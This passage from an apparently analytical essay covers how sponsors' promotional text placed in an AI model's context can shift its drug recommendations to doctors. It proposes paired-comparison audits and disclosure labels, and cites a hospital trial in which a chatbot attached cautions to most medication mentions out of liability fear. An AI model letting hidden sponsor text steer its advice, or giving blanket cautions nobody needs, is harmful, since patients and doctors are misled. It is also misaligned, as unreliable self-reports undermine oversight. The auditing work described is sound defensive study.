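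The doctor has the same difficulty as the volunteers. Even if she knew that at least a quarter of the telmisartan recommendations depended on the advertisement, she couldn't correct for that by prescribing one patient a quarter less. She has to choose one drug, so the warning helps only if it leads her to compare the four drugs again.

A doctor might also think that the warning label is meant for other doctors, which would give her little reason to act on it. In a survey that Michael Steinman and colleagues published in 2001, 61% of 105 trainee doctors at an American hospital program said that drug company promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. The survey didn't measure prescribing, so some of the 61% may well have been right about themselves.

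Neither study involved AI, and guessing the value of coins is far from treating patients. A direct test would measure what doctors prescribe after reading a model's answer. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to four groups that all see the same cases:

- answers written without an advertisement;
- answers written with one, and no disclosure;
- the same answers with a label about the advertisement;
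- the same answers with the label and a button that asks the question again without the advertisement.

If the doctors chose telmisartan in 35% of cases in the first group, 45% in the second and 44% in the third, the label would have made very little difference, even if every doctor had read it. If the figure fell to 37% in the fourth group, the second answer would be the useful part. FDA already notes that developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, and a trial like this would naturally extend that testing.

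### The warnings that models give now

*Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of 41 models, found that models told clinicians to consult a professional much less often than they told patients to. The gap was widest for questions about therapy and medication. For medication questions, the models gave this advice in 58% of answers to clinicians and over 95% of answers to patients and caregivers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it in 18% of its answers to clinicians and 86% of its answers to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to nearly everyone.

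The lower rate is mostly sensible, since a psychiatrist doesn't need a chatbot to suggest seeing a psychiatrist. But *Curbside Chatbots* also found that clinicians received more specific advice about drugs. Asked openly what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models named lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When they mentioned it, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 answers to clinicians and only 4 of 265 to caregivers and patients.

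Readers who can prescribe a drug are therefore the most likely to get its name and dose and the least likely to get a warning. A seller would gain the most from influencing the answers these readers get.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Two human coders checked whether answers advised seeing a professional and agreed on 77% of them, but their agreement was only 0.39 after correcting for chance. The humans found the advice in 74% of those answers, while the judging model found it in 85%. These disagreements are probably too small to explain the difference between clinicians and patients.

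### What cautious advice did in a hospital

General caution may change the care patients receive. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long randomized experiment at a large public hospital in China, with over 10,000 outpatient visits. A random half of the participating doctors' patients could use a chatbot before their appointment to describe their symptoms and get free personalized guidance.

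The chatbot was more cautious about drugs than about tests. It attached cautions to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. No advertiser was involved, and Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability. A developer might get into trouble over a harmful drug recommendation, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test.

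Doctors then prescribed less and tested more. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits with any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If access made no difference to the other 83%, the effect on those who used it must have been about six times as large:

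$$\frac{-4.6}{0.17} \approx -27 \text{ points for prescriptions}, \qquad \frac{2.7}{0.17} \approx 16 \text{ points for tests}$$

Those effects are very large, given that the doctor never read the conversation. They apply only to the kind of patient who accepts the offer, and those who accepted were younger than average, more often male and more often employed.

The advice led to changes mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and to few among those who stressed their own authority. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the doctors changed how they treated patients without access. Total spending stayed the same, and they could not tell whether patients were better off.

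The experiment compared a cautious chatbot with no chatbot. Patients who used it may also have described their symptoms better or known more about their options, and either could affect what the doctor did. The results match the direction of the chatbot's advice, which is good evidence that the direction mattered. Measuring how much of the effect came from that direction would require a trial with a more neutral chatbot.

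The trial shows how advertising could influence a doctor's decisions through the patient, rather than through the doctor's own software. A patient whose chatbot had recommended telmisartan might ask for it by name, and the more willing his doctor was to listen, the more the request could affect his treatment. Crossman and colleagues worry about such requests for branded treatments. The chatbot's caution would offer little protection, because it discouraged medication in general, whereas an advertisement changes which medication the patient asks for.

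### What each safeguard can know

Someone other than the doctor has to supply the information about an advertisement's influence, and each possible source has a blind spot.

| Source of information | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's records | What the operator inserted in this conversation, and who paid for it | Whether it changed the answer |
| Paired comparisons | How much it changes answers on average in the cases tested | Whether it changed this answer |
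| The model's own report | In principle, whether it affected this answer | Whether the report is true |

The operator's records work best for text that the operator inserted on purpose. If the software retrieves a web page, the operator can record the address but may not know that a paragraph on the page came from a drug company.

A paired comparison gives the doctor only the advertisement's average effect. For patients like hers, the advertisement might have no effect, or it might determine the choice every time.

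Only the model's own report of what influenced its answer could be about a clinician's particular patient, but such reports are unreliable. A hospital should therefore measure how often they are right before displaying them.

The operator's records and the paired comparisons can fill some of each other's gaps. With both, the operator could write a label for the software to display, without asking the model anything: "The context for this answer included an advertisement for telmisartan. In tests on similar cases, it raised telmisartan recommendations from 35% to 48%." The doctor still wouldn't know whether the advertisement had changed her answer, but she would know how worried to be.

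Wójcik and colleagues also recommend paired comparisons, but they include the links and buttons as well as the text. They also recommend disclosing who owns the product and how it earns money. They don't treat a difference as proof of bad intent. The product might link to the hospital's own clinic because the clinic already has the patient's records. If such reasons don't explain the difference, it should be investigated further.

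### A test a hospital could run

Suppose the hospital is considering the doctor's software, and the company that sells it accepts that sponsors' text can enter the context. The hospital could run its own paired comparison:

1. Its doctors write cases in which at least two drugs are acceptable. Before seeing any answers, they record which drugs those are, with local prices.
2. The company supplies two versions of the software that differ only in whether they include the sponsors' text.
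3. The hospital runs each case many times on both versions, in a new conversation each time.
4. For each case, it calculates the shift toward the sponsor's drug, and then averages the shifts over all cases.
5. Staff who don't know which version wrote an answer check it for the sponsor's claims and for any mention of the sponsor.

The second step depends on the company, because the hospital can't remove instructions it can't see. The hospital should therefore insist on both versions before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

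The number of cases matters more than the number of runs. If shifts vary between cases with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the model chooses the drug at a rate of about $p$, and the hospital runs $m$ conversations per version for each of $K$ cases, the margin of error for the average shift is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 2p(1-p)/m}{K}}$$

The main advertising experiment suggested that $\tau$ could be around 20 percentage points for some models. With that value and $p = 40\%$, the hospital could get a margin of 5 points in any of these ways:

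| Runs per version | Cases needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 209 | 2,090 |
| 20 | 99 | 3,960 |
| 100 | 69 | 13,800 |

Answers are easier to get than doctors' time, so running each of about 100 cases 20 times seems a sensible compromise. Running each case 100 times would save the doctors 30 cases but more than triple the number of answers.

The hospital should set its threshold before the test, based on what a shift would cost. Suppose its doctors start 10,000 patients a year on a blood pressure drug, and telmisartan costs $10 a month more than the alternatives. A shift of 13 percentage points would move 1,300 patients to telmisartan and cost $156,000 in the first year if all of them took it for 12 months. A shift of 2 points would cost $24,000. If the sponsor's drug costs the same as the others, the hospital may care more about side effects, or about the principle that sponsors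 should not influence prescribing.

The hospital should approve the software only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the shift lies below its threshold. If the threshold is 10 points and the margin of error is 5, a product with a measured shift of 3 points would pass and one with a shift of 6 would fail. The hospital should not approve the software just because the test found no statistically significant shift. With only 10 cases and 20 runs, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so a measured shift of 13 points would not be significant.

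The average could look good even if the advertisement reversed the answer for one kind of patient and did nothing for the rest. Doctors should look at every case that shifts by 50 points or more in either direction, because chance alone would rarely cause a shift that large with 20 runs per version.

Recommendations of drugs that would harm the patient need a separate, much stricter limit. Even if the software made no such recommendation in 300 varied trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. The hospital would need around 3,000 trials without a harmful recommendation to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

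The results would apply only to the version tested, so the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the company changed the model or a sponsor changed its text. The test would not cover the free tools its doctors use on their own phones.

### Keeping promotional text out

The hospital could avoid much of this by requiring the company to keep promotional text out of the model's context. The company could still sell advertisements beside the answer, where the doctor can recognize them as advertisements. Nobody would have to estimate how much the advertisement changed the answer, and the doctor wouldn't have to decide how much less to trust it. The company would probably lose some income, since a sponsor is likely to pay more for a place in the recommendation than for a banner next to it.

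This rule is also easier to check than a promise that advertisements don't influence answers. An auditor can search a sample of the recorded contexts for sponsors' text. The auditor could also compare answers to the same small set of questions with advertising switched on and off. A clear difference would mean that advertising was still affecting the answers.

The rule can't remove every commercial influence. Drug companies write the prescribing information that the FDA approves and pay for many of the large trials that guidelines rely on. Software that excluded everything a company had written or funded would leave the doctor worse informed about telmisartan. The operator could allow approved prescribing information and published trials but exclude advertisements, brochures and sponsored articles. A favourable review article by doctors whom the manufacturer has paid would fall in between.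 The software could include it and show the authors' funding next to any claim the model takes from it.

The rule also would not affect marketing already in the model's training data, or pages written to look independent. To check for these influences, the hospital would need to test the model on cases with no sponsor's text, compare the drugs the model recommends most often with those the hospital's own specialists would choose, and ask the specialists whether the differences have a medical reason.
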